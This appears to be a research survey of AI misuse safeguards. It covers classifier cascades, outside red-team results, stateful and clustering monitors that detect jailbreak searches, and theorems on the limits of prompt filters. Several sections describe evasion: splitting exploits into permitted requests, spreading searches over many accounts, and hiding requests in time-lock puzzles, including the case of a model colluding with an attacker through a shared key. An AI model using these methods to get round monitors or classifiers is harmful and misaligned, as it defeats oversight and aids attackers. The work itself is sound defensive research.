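Anthropic still offers its most capable model as both Fable and Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), organisations that need the model for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes their cyber safeguards. A probe scores all traffic and passes anything it flags as related to cybersecurity to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The probe's and classifier's verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. The training data included attacks that automated testers generated over repeated rounds, and gave more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

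When the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. False positives therefore do less harm, because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one from a model they didn't choose.

The classifiers consistently flagged requests in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers flag the requests, and the capability tests were not attempts to evade the classifiers. A successful jailbreak would give the attacker answers from Fable 5.1, the stronger model.

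Anthropic reduced wrongful blocks partly by changing what the classifiers should block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to search. The new classifiers also block much less defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, than Fable 5's did. They still block more of it than the classifiers on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

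Anthropic made a larger change to Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. It cut blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The percentage alone doesn't show whether any of the eliminated blocks had stopped a real attempt to get dangerous help.

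### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also uses several layers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists model alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes jailbreak tests with a fixed set of attacks and with multi-turn conversations.

OpenAI had used a cascade of classifiers for biology since 2025. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first decided whether a conversation was about biology, and one that used more compute then examined those that were. Anthropic's January 2026 system looked for jailbreak attempts from its first stage, but the cyber probe on Fable 5.1 is closer to OpenAI's topic filter. A topic filter sends more harmless traffic on for further examination, which takes more compute, but an attacker has to hide the whole subject of a conversation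 from it, not just the harmful intent.

Google, for its part, runs the cyberattack probes of Kramár and colleagues in Gemini.

### When one layer hides a weakness in another

One layer can hide another's failure, because a test of the complete system doesn't show which layer stopped a request. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio avoided this problem by testing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release with different safeguards switched on. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without its biology classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Earlier OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests even with their classifiers off.

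Every version with the full production safeguards refused the task every time, so testing only the complete system would have missed the problem. An attack that got past the classifiers would probably have met little further resistance on this task. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version whose own training led it to refuse every request in the test.

Anthropic's results include a smaller change of the same kind. Without a system prompt or the extra production safeguards, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses counted as harmful discouraged the harmful act but included too much practical detail. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app, both models gave harmless responses to 99.5% of the requests.

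### Outside tests of Fable 5.1

In one of Anthropic's tests, an attacking model could make up to 400 calls to try to get the protected model to complete a cyberattack in an isolated environment. After each block, the attacker could go back and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

Three outside companies also tested the safeguards. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which could serve either defence or attack. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In a separate set of 24 scenarios, it got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities, which the policy allows, but not to produce a working exploit.

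Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing the system and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and no way to produce a complete working exploit with Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. One was ordinary defensive work. The other ten consisted of requests that the policy allows individually, and four of the ten led to a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model.

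Anthropic points out that the second model supplied the critical steps in all four cases, and expects that less capable models could achieve similar results on their own. It also notes that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. In these ten cases the classifiers mostly applied the policy correctly to each request, so scoring single exchanges more accurately would not have stopped them. A defender would have to monitor across queries to connect the requests.

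## Detecting the search from its queries

An automated search is easier to recognise from many queries than from one. The message that gets past a detector may look harmless, but the search usually sent thousands of similar messages first, and the detector blocked many of them. Lowd and Meek's slow search, for example, sent nearly 62,000 test emails to find good words to use against the naive Bayes filter.

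Most detectors ignore this history because they judge each query separately. A stateful detector records earlier queries and uses them to judge each new one. Its decision on query $x_t$ is $C(x_t, S_{t-1})$ instead of $C(x_t)$, where $S_{t-1}$ is the record so far. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, where an attacker looks for a slight change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture.

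### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, designed a detector for a service whose customers send images from registered accounts:

1. A neural network $E$ turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Images that look alike get similar lists.
2. The detector stores the lists from each account.
3. For a new image $x$, it finds the $k$ most similar images in the account's record, $x_1, \ldots, x_k$, and computes the mean distance to them:

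$$\bar{d}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert E(x) - E(x_i)\rVert$$

4. If the mean distance is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and the operator closes the account.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the threshold is 1. A query at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the three nearest earlier queries has a mean distance of 0.3, so the detector flags it. If a customer accidentally sends the same picture twice, the second query might have distances of 0, 5 and 7. Its mean distance is 4, so the detector doesn't flag it.

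Chen and colleagues set $k$ to 50 and chose a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order. They then ran two known attacks. One needed an average of 325,200 queries per altered image and triggered 6,377 detections. The other needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Each attack triggered about one detection for every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier images for its comparison and clears its record after each detection, so it caught these attacks almost as soon as it could.

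Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence makes them expensive, because the attacker loses an account with each detection. When the researchers disguised the queries to look less alike, the most effective disguise reduced the number of detections to 97 and the success rate to 76%.

An attacker could instead use one account and wait for the detector to delete old queries. If the detector keeps queries for 100 hours, waiting out 97 detections takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year. A customer who sent 1,800 images a minute, the limit on one commercial service at the time, would fill only 5.5 gigabytes of storage in those 100 hours.

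### Fingerprints that cover every account

If a detector keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker with many accounts can evade it more easily. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all users, which requires a much faster method of comparison.

Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window of 20 values along the image, one value at a time, and applies a one-way hash function to the contents of each window. Nobody can feasibly recover the contents from the resulting number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps the top 50 in numerical order as the image's fingerprint, and flags any query whose fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with that of an earlier query.

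Changing one value in the image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so on average it replaces less than one of the 50 hashes. The hashes also depend on a secret random value, which prevents an attacker from calculating which changes would alter the fingerprint most.

Blacklight detected four of the five attacks tested within seven queries on average, and the fifth within 48. It rejected each flagged query but left the account open, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In the same comparison, attackers who kept going after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector, which flagged fewer than 2% of their queries. It flagged so few because it needs 50 stored images to detect an attack and clears its record after each detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51.

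Rejecting single queries also does less harm than closing accounts when the detector is wrong. But it works only if the detector catches nearly all of an attack's queries, because every query that gets through gives the attacker information. Blacklight can delete its record of queries once a day to save space. An attacker who paused after each rejection until the next deletion would have needed about three years to complete even the fastest attack.

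### The shape and order of a search

Blacklight checks whether a new query closely matches any earlier one. A later attack used the rejections to determine how different its queries had to be, then made them just different enough to avoid a match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack succeeded against Blacklight 77.63% of the time in tests.

Their own method examines a whole series of queries together. It builds a graph in which each query is a point linked to the most similar earlier queries. An attack typically tries many small variations on one image, moves to a better image, and repeats. The attack's graph therefore looks like a chain of clusters, each spreading out from a centre. Harmless queries link to whichever earlier ones happen to be nearest and form no such pattern.

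The method first uses the similarity of linked queries to filter out most harmless traffic. A neural network trained on graphs then classifies the remaining traffic by the shape of its query graph. This reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 4.08%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

A detector that relies on similarity alone may also flag harmless queries, such as the thousands of nearly identical pictures that a security camera may send. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) avoids this by also checking how the classifier's scores change over time. An attack's scores drift in one direction because each query builds on the last. In the invented spam filter, for example, greedy search produced scores of 2.5, 1.9, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7. The scores for camera pictures go up and down without a pattern. The defender can use the scores even if the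 attacker receives only labels.

The method first groups similar queries. Once a group has 15, it applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether successive values in a series are related:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{\hat{\rho}_j^{\,2}}{n-j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of scores, and $\hat{\rho}_j$ is the correlation between scores that are $j$ places apart, for gaps of up to $h$. A large $Q$ is unlikely to arise by chance. With 15 scores and only neighbouring ones compared, a correlation of 0.7 gives $Q = 8.9$, which unrelated scores would reach about 0.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives $Q = 0.7$, which they would reach 39% of the time. The method flags a group if the probability of unrelated scores reaching its $Q$ is below 2.5%.

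On one large image collection, the new method's average false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its standard settings. With settings that avoided false alarms, Blacklight caught only 54% of attack queries, while the new method caught practically all. These false-positive rates are much higher than ordinary traffic would produce, because the researchers deliberately made 28% of the test queries camera stills.

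### What changes with text

Researchers tested all these methods only on images, although the idea behind Blacklight's fingerprints came from programs that detect plagiarism and spam. An altered image has to stay close to the original, which keeps an attacker's queries close together. But an attacker can reword a jailbreak freely, so a detector for text has to compare meanings.

Harmless texts are also more alike than harmless photographs. On the same day, thousands of people may ask a chat assistant to shorten a cover letter. Someone whose innocent question about a medicine gets blocked may reword it several times until it goes through, which looks like a small search. A text detector must therefore judge both how similar the queries in a group are and what they are about.

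In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for cyberattacks that are split into innocent-looking tasks and spread over many accounts. An ordinary detector first scores each conversation. The monitor then uses an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that represent its meaning, to group the conversation with similar ones from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they are part of an attack.

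Comparing a conversation with the centre of each cluster is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. An ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, with false-positive rates of 1.47%, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%.

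Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its workings. Brown and colleagues were surprised that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch. The attackers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak, so the monitor flagged more of their requests as related activity built up, even when they changed accounts.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, November 2026) was the first published test of this kind of monitor against automated searches for jailbreaks. The test used 35 harmful requests and a simplified version of Brown and colleagues' design, in which a language model reviews any cluster with at least five queries. If it judges the cluster harmful, the system blocks every later query that falls into it.

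| | Separate queries only | With clusters |
|---|---|---|
| First search, success rate | 77% | 0% |
| Second search, success rate | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless queries blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

An attack counts as successful if the defence lets the harmful request through, since the researchers did not grade the protected model's answers. Both searches learn by comparing queries that pass with queries that fail, so they have nothing to learn from once the system blocks a whole cluster. But when the researchers adapted the searches to the defence, nearly every harmful request got through, so the low figures in the table apply only to attackers who don't account for the monitoring.

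The system would also block 35,000 out of a million harmless queries, compared with 3,500 without clusters. Anthropic's probe and external classifier flagged 500 per million on real traffic. Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models with written instructions and left reducing the false alarms to future work. A trained classifier with better instructions might reduce them.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower false-positive rate for a different problem, detecting harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions. One network learns to represent questions similarly if they serve the same harmful aim, even if their subjects differ. A second, frozen network helps prevent false alarms about people who merely ask about the same subject. The system needs no account information. In the test, it caught more than 76% of harmful aims, with a false-positive rate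 below 0.2%. These figures don't show how well it would detect a search, because a search's queries are variations on one text, while the parts of a split request differ in subject.

### The UK AI Security Institute's recommendation

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated search had beaten production classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The search needed 660,000 queries against one and 800,000 against the other, and it drew many flags. In the accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers should supplement detectors that judge single exchanges with "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across traffic.

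The Institute told both companies before it published. Both developed countermeasures for this particular search, and the Institute is helping to test and improve them. It expects that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because the search is a general method and would adjust to a new classifier.

The Institute also notes that it ran the search on accounts exempt from bans. Repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account, so the result shows that the classifiers could be beaten, but not that an ordinary customer could have sent enough queries to do it.

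### Counting blocks on each account

The simplest way to monitor across queries is to count how many of each account's queries the detector has blocked. If a search sent 100,000 queries from a single account and the detector blocked 90% of them, the resulting 90,000 blocks would be easy to notice.

Suppose the attacker spreads the search over 10,000 accounts, each of which sends ten queries and has about nine blocked. An ordinary user who sends 200 queries to a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% has 0.2 blocked on average. If wrongful blocks occur at random, the chance that such a user has nine or more is about one in a trillion, so the attacker's accounts still stand out.

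If an operator banned every account at its fifth block, about two in a million ordinary users would lose their accounts, and the attacker would need around 18,000 accounts for a search that is blocked 90,000 times. An attacker with 100,000 accounts would send one query from each, so no account would have more than one block. About 18% of ordinary users also have at least one block, so the number of blocks per account would no longer identify the attacker.

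Some users get more wrongful blocks than others, however. A chemistry teacher or security researcher may ask about sensitive subjects every day. If the detector wrongly blocks 5% of their queries, they get ten blocks in 200 queries, which is more than each of the attacker's 10,000 accounts has. The share of queries blocked distinguishes them from the attacker better, since it is 5% for the teacher and 90% for the attacker. But the attacker can lower that share by also sending harmless queries.

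A well-funded attacker can obtain tens of thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, or about 670 each. SecurityBrief UK reports that one reseller ran over 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. An attacker could spread a search for jailbreaks over many accounts in the same way.

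Anthropic says it now looks for coordinated activity across accounts. If an operator can link accounts, for example through a shared payment card or similar queries, it can count their blocks together. In the example, linking just 100 of the 10,000 accounts would reveal about 900 blocks. But people at a university or customers of a reseller may share some of these details, so a mistaken link can make an innocent account look guilty.

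### Detection against false alarms

An operator can catch more searches by treating less similar queries as related, but will then group more harmless queries together too. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on this trade-off. In the simplest case, the detector flags a query only if its fingerprint is identical to an earlier one. Let $\alpha$ be the false-positive rate, and let $q$ be the probability that the attacker's random change alters the fingerprint of a typical query. The detection rate $D$ then satisfies

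$$D \leq 1 - q(1-\alpha)$$

If $q$ is 0.3 and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the detector can catch at most about 70% of the attacker's changed queries. With the same $q$, catching 90% would require a false-positive rate of at least 67%. A coarser fingerprint would lower $q$, but more harmless queries would share a fingerprint by chance.

A more general version of the proof covers detectors that measure distances. It compares the size of the attacker's changes with the average distance between harmless queries. When the changes are much smaller than that distance, the theorem allows nearly perfect detection with few false alarms, which fits the early results on images. As the changes grow beyond that distance, the highest possible detection rate falls towards zero unless the operator accepts more false alarms.

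Text seems worse for the defender on both counts, since harmless requests can be very similar and an attacker can change the wording a lot. But the proof assumes the attacker adds random noise to a list of numbers, such as pixel values, so it gives no exact limit for text.

False alarms also increase with the amount of stored traffic. If two unrelated queries match by accident once in a billion comparisons, a new query compared with a million stored ones has a 0.1% chance of a false match. With 100 million stored queries, the chance is almost 10%. Brown and colleagues likewise found that their monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

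Attackers can also deliberately cause false alarms to get the operator to switch the monitoring off. In one of Sabolić and colleagues' tests, hostile queries roughly doubled the share of harmless traffic that the system blocked.

### Storage and privacy

Blacklight needs about two gigabytes to store the fingerprints of a million queries, and it can then discard the images. Chen and colleagues also preferred to store lists of numbers rather than images, partly because keeping users' images for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk.

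Text monitors that use a language model to review clusters can't avoid this risk as easily, because the model has to read the original queries. The operator must keep some users' messages and compare them with other users' messages. Deleting them sooner protects privacy but shortens the time the operator has to recognise a slow search. The operator could store less text by keeping only suspicious messages, but might lose innocent-looking ones needed to recognise the pattern.

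### Searches that the defender never receives

A stateful detector can recognise only the queries that reach it. An attacker who searches on a copy of an open model sends nothing to the target system until the insertion is finished, and if the insertion transfers, one query may be enough. A more efficient search would also give the detector fewer queries to work with. The Blacklight paper simulated this by keeping only ten queries from each attack, and the detection rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack.

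Chen and colleagues therefore recommend combining a stateful detector with a classifier trained on attacks prepared against other models. In their tests with images, this training reduced the success rate of one kind of transferred attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

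## What theory says about the limits of prompt filters

Every defence described so far misses some attacks. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some language models, a prompt filter (a detector that judges the prompt before the model answers) can't tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model, however much developers improve it. The proof relies on assumptions from cryptography, and the researchers designed these models to have this weakness.

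### Computational indistinguishability

Two collections of texts can differ even though no program can tell them apart in the time available. To make this precise, cryptographers consider a program $D$ that reads one text and outputs 1 or 0. If $X$ is a random text from the first collection and $Y$ a random text from the second, the program's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[D(X)=1]-\Pr[D(Y)=1]\big|$$

A program that guesses has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. The collections are computationally indistinguishable if every program within a given computing limit has an advantage too small to be useful. A program without that limit might still separate them perfectly.

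A prompt filter is a program of this kind, where 1 means "block". Its advantage is the difference between the share of harmful prompts it blocks and its false-positive rate. Suppose no fast filter can have an advantage above 0.01 percentage points. A fast filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless prompts then blocks at most 0.11% of harmful ones. To block 90% of harmful prompts, it would have to block about 90% of harmless ones too.

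### Puzzles that take a set time to solve

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A computer can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. In their version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers $p$ and $q$ to get $n$, and picks a number $r$. The solution is the remainder

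$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

Without the primes, the only known method is to square $r$ and take the remainder, $t$ times in a row. The maker knows the primes, so they can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

For example, take $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. A solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker divides $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes $2^4 = 16$ directly. With much larger primes and a $t$ in the billions, the maker's calculation is still short, while the solver needs billions of steps. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades.

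### The theorem on prompts

Let $M$ be any language model, $t$ the time it needs per token, and $G$ a program that writes harmless prompts. According to the theorem, there is another model $M'$, somewhat slower than $M$, and a program $G'$ that converts a harmful request $m$ into a new prompt, such that:

1. $M'$ responds to the converted prompt almost exactly as $M$ would respond to $m$ itself.
2. $M'$ responds to nearly all of $G$'s harmless prompts exactly as $M$ does.
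3. No filter that takes much less time than $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, can distinguish the converted prompts from harmless ones with more than a small advantage.

The converted prompt reads like an ordinary one but contains a hidden puzzle that conceals the request. $M'$ can run long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter can't run long enough even to detect whether there is one. Running $G'$ requires no secret from $M'$, so any user could do it.

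| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzles have no shortcut | A fast filter could otherwise uncover the request |
| Harmless prompts vary a lot | An ordinary-looking prompt needs room to conceal a puzzle |
| Harmful requests are a tiny share of possible messages | $M'$ would otherwise find "hidden requests" in harmless prompts by accident |
| The filter allows most harmless prompts | A filter could otherwise succeed by blocking everything |
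| The filter is much faster than the model | A slower filter could solve the puzzle itself |

### How large the gap has to be

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, defends the last assumption by pointing to current products. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chat models. Larger guards would add delay and cost.

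But the theorem requires a bigger gap than this comparison suggests. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 and the model takes $10^{12}$ steps. The theorem then covers only filters that take far fewer than $10^6$ steps. A filter that used a hundredth of the model's time would take $10^{10}$ steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of the gap between a filter and the model it protects, because solving the puzzle depends on how many steps a system can take one after another. Running many filters in parallel doesn't help. A model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers takes far more successive steps than a classifier that reads the prompt once, so the gap may be wider than their difference in size suggests.

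*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, gives two further reasons for assuming a filter weaker than the model. If the filter were as capable as the model, an operator could use it in place of the model. The operator would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe, which is the original problem again.

The proof does not need the gap if the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, no filter that runs in polynomial time can recognise the harmful prompts. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for feasible computation, and it includes filters slower than the model. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. If a hidden watermark can survive a certain kind of rewriting, a hidden request can too, provided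 the attacker and the model share a key.

### The theorem on answers

The second theorem describes a setting in which output filters fail, even though they read the model's answer as well as the prompt, and even when they use more computation than the model.

The setting includes a harm measure, which scores each answer by the damage it will eventually do. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure, because it represents what happens in the world, and calculating it may take far more computing power than either has. For every model $M$, the theorem provides a model $M'$ that is about as fast and a harm measure by which the answers of $M'$ are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish those answers from the ones $M$ gives to a harmless prompt. $M'$ makes puzzles instead of solving them. Making a puzzle is quick, so the filter can fail even when it runs for longer than the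 model.

Ball and colleagues give an example of harm that is hard to recognise: a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Jailbreaks more often involve harm of this second kind, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs an answer they can read and follow. An attacker could in principle take the time to open a locked answer, but only if the model writes such answers.

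Output filters could still work under the first theorem, because $M'$ responds to a hidden request as $M$ would respond to the plain one, so its answer is openly harmful. An exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt, could block that answer without solving the puzzle. Adding the prompt doesn't help against the answers in the second theorem, because the prompt can be harmless too.

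### Intelligence and judgment

Ball and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They mean that developers can't make a powerful model safe by leaving it as it is and using outside filters to decide what is harmful. They apply the argument to the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others, which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the actions of other systems. They argue that a weaker checker would miss some harmful prompts, and a checker as capable as the system it guards would make that system unnecessary.

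The second half of this argument assumes that recognising harm takes as much ability as doing the work. Recognising harm often takes less, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one, but it can also take more. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some tasks, detecting an adversarial input is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's answer to it.

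The 2026 version has a new title and moves the discussion of judgment to an appendix. It concludes that filtering requires about as much computing as the model, along with access to the model's internals, and that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". The theorems only partly support this. They show that outside filters with far less computing fail for some models, but they don't show that equal computing and inside access would be enough. They also concern the time a filter spends on a prompt, not a company's safety budget.

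### Hard cases and deployed models

The theorem proves that models with this weakness can exist. As Marinov and Fitzgerald point out, it does not show that any particular deployed model has it, because $M'$ is a new model the proof builds around $M$. An honestly trained chat model has no hidden routine for finding and solving puzzles, so it would treat a converted prompt as the ordinary text it appears to be. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the results should hold for any filter-based system, which is a broader claim than the theorem proves.

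The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a search would succeed or how many queries it would take. $G'$ writes its prompts directly, without trying any on the filter, whereas the searches in earlier sections start from a readable request and add tokens until the score falls.

Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have later caused real losses. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million through a seemingly purely theoretical flaw in contracts on the Ethereum network. The argument is strongest for outsiders such as regulators, who may have to judge a proprietary model without inspecting it. They can't rule out that the model resembles $M'$, whereas a developer knows how it trained its own model.

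Experiments inspired by the theorem have got harmful requests past real filters by encoding them in a way that takes some work to decode, so a gap in ability between filter and model can matter in practice. But Jaiden Fairoze, who led one of the studies, told Quanta Magazine that it didn't use real cryptography. A better filter could therefore learn to decode such requests, whereas no fast filter could solve a time-lock puzzle.

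### Detectors with more computing or inside access

If the detector is as capable as the protected model, the first theorem no longer applies, because the detector has time to solve the puzzle. However, Marinov and Fitzgerald note that inputs designed to mislead the detector itself might still fool it.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, studied a different gap, the one between attacker and defender. They proved that for every classification task that a program can learn efficiently enough, at least one of two things exists:

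- an attack using about $S$ units of computing that fools every defender with far less than $\sqrt{S}$
- a defence using about $S$ units that withstands every attacker with far less than $\sqrt{S}$

With $S = 10^{12}$, the weaker side has far fewer than a million units. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two exists for jailbreak detection.

They also proved that a defence that does extra computation after it receives an input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on an artificial task and several cryptographic assumptions, but it gives some theoretical support for letting a detector spend longer on suspicious prompts.

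The first theorem also doesn't apply to a detector that reads the protected model's activations, because it covers only filters without access to the model's internals. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external guards for not using this information. Access would help a lot with $M'$, because once $M'$ has solved the puzzle, it runs $M$ on the plain request, and a probe that recognises such requests in $M$ could recognise this one.

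Other models could be harder to inspect. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and a defender tries to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do this for all functions computable by polynomial-size circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit. Efficient defence is possible for simpler kinds of function, including any kind that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Access to a model's internals therefore doesn't guarantee in general that a defender can detect a trigger, but ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a model in this way.

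### Why certified guarantees still hold

The erase-and-check guarantee covers only requests that the underlying filter already flags when nothing has been added, so it does not contradict the theorem on prompts.

The prompts in the theorem contain no readable request, so removing tokens doesn't expose one. Erase-and-check is a prompt filter, so the theorem applies to the whole procedure if all its checks together are fast enough.

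A classifier that may answer "I don't know" can sometimes have guarantees against arbitrary inputs. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that such a classifier can be built to abstain rarely on ordinary inputs and, with high probability, either abstain or answer correctly on adversarial ones. But the guarantee requires the correct rule to belong to a known and sufficiently simple class, and nobody has such a class for harmful requests.

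### Limits that more computing can't remove

A filter cannot enforce some policies perfectly, however long it runs. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce every possible text, a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable when some program always finishes with the right verdict. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action is not, and any guard that blocks all such programs also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. Ball and colleagues show that even when a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use.

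If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are possible, so a perfect guard exists in principle, though it may be impractical to find or run. Amer and colleagues also stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, since a guard could make its infinitely many mistakes on texts that almost never occur.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, ran experiments to look for a minimum rate of harmful answers. The rate fell as filters used more computing, then levelled off above zero. However, the filters and the test for harm relied largely on keywords, so the rate may have levelled off only because they were crude.

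Perfect enforcement is sometimes easier for actions than for text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly if it observes everything a running program does and can stop each action before it happens. It doesn't have to predict the program's behavior from its code. This works only when the action itself is the violation. If a program does harm by writing dangerous instructions to a file, writing to the file is an ordinary action, so the monitor has to evaluate the text.
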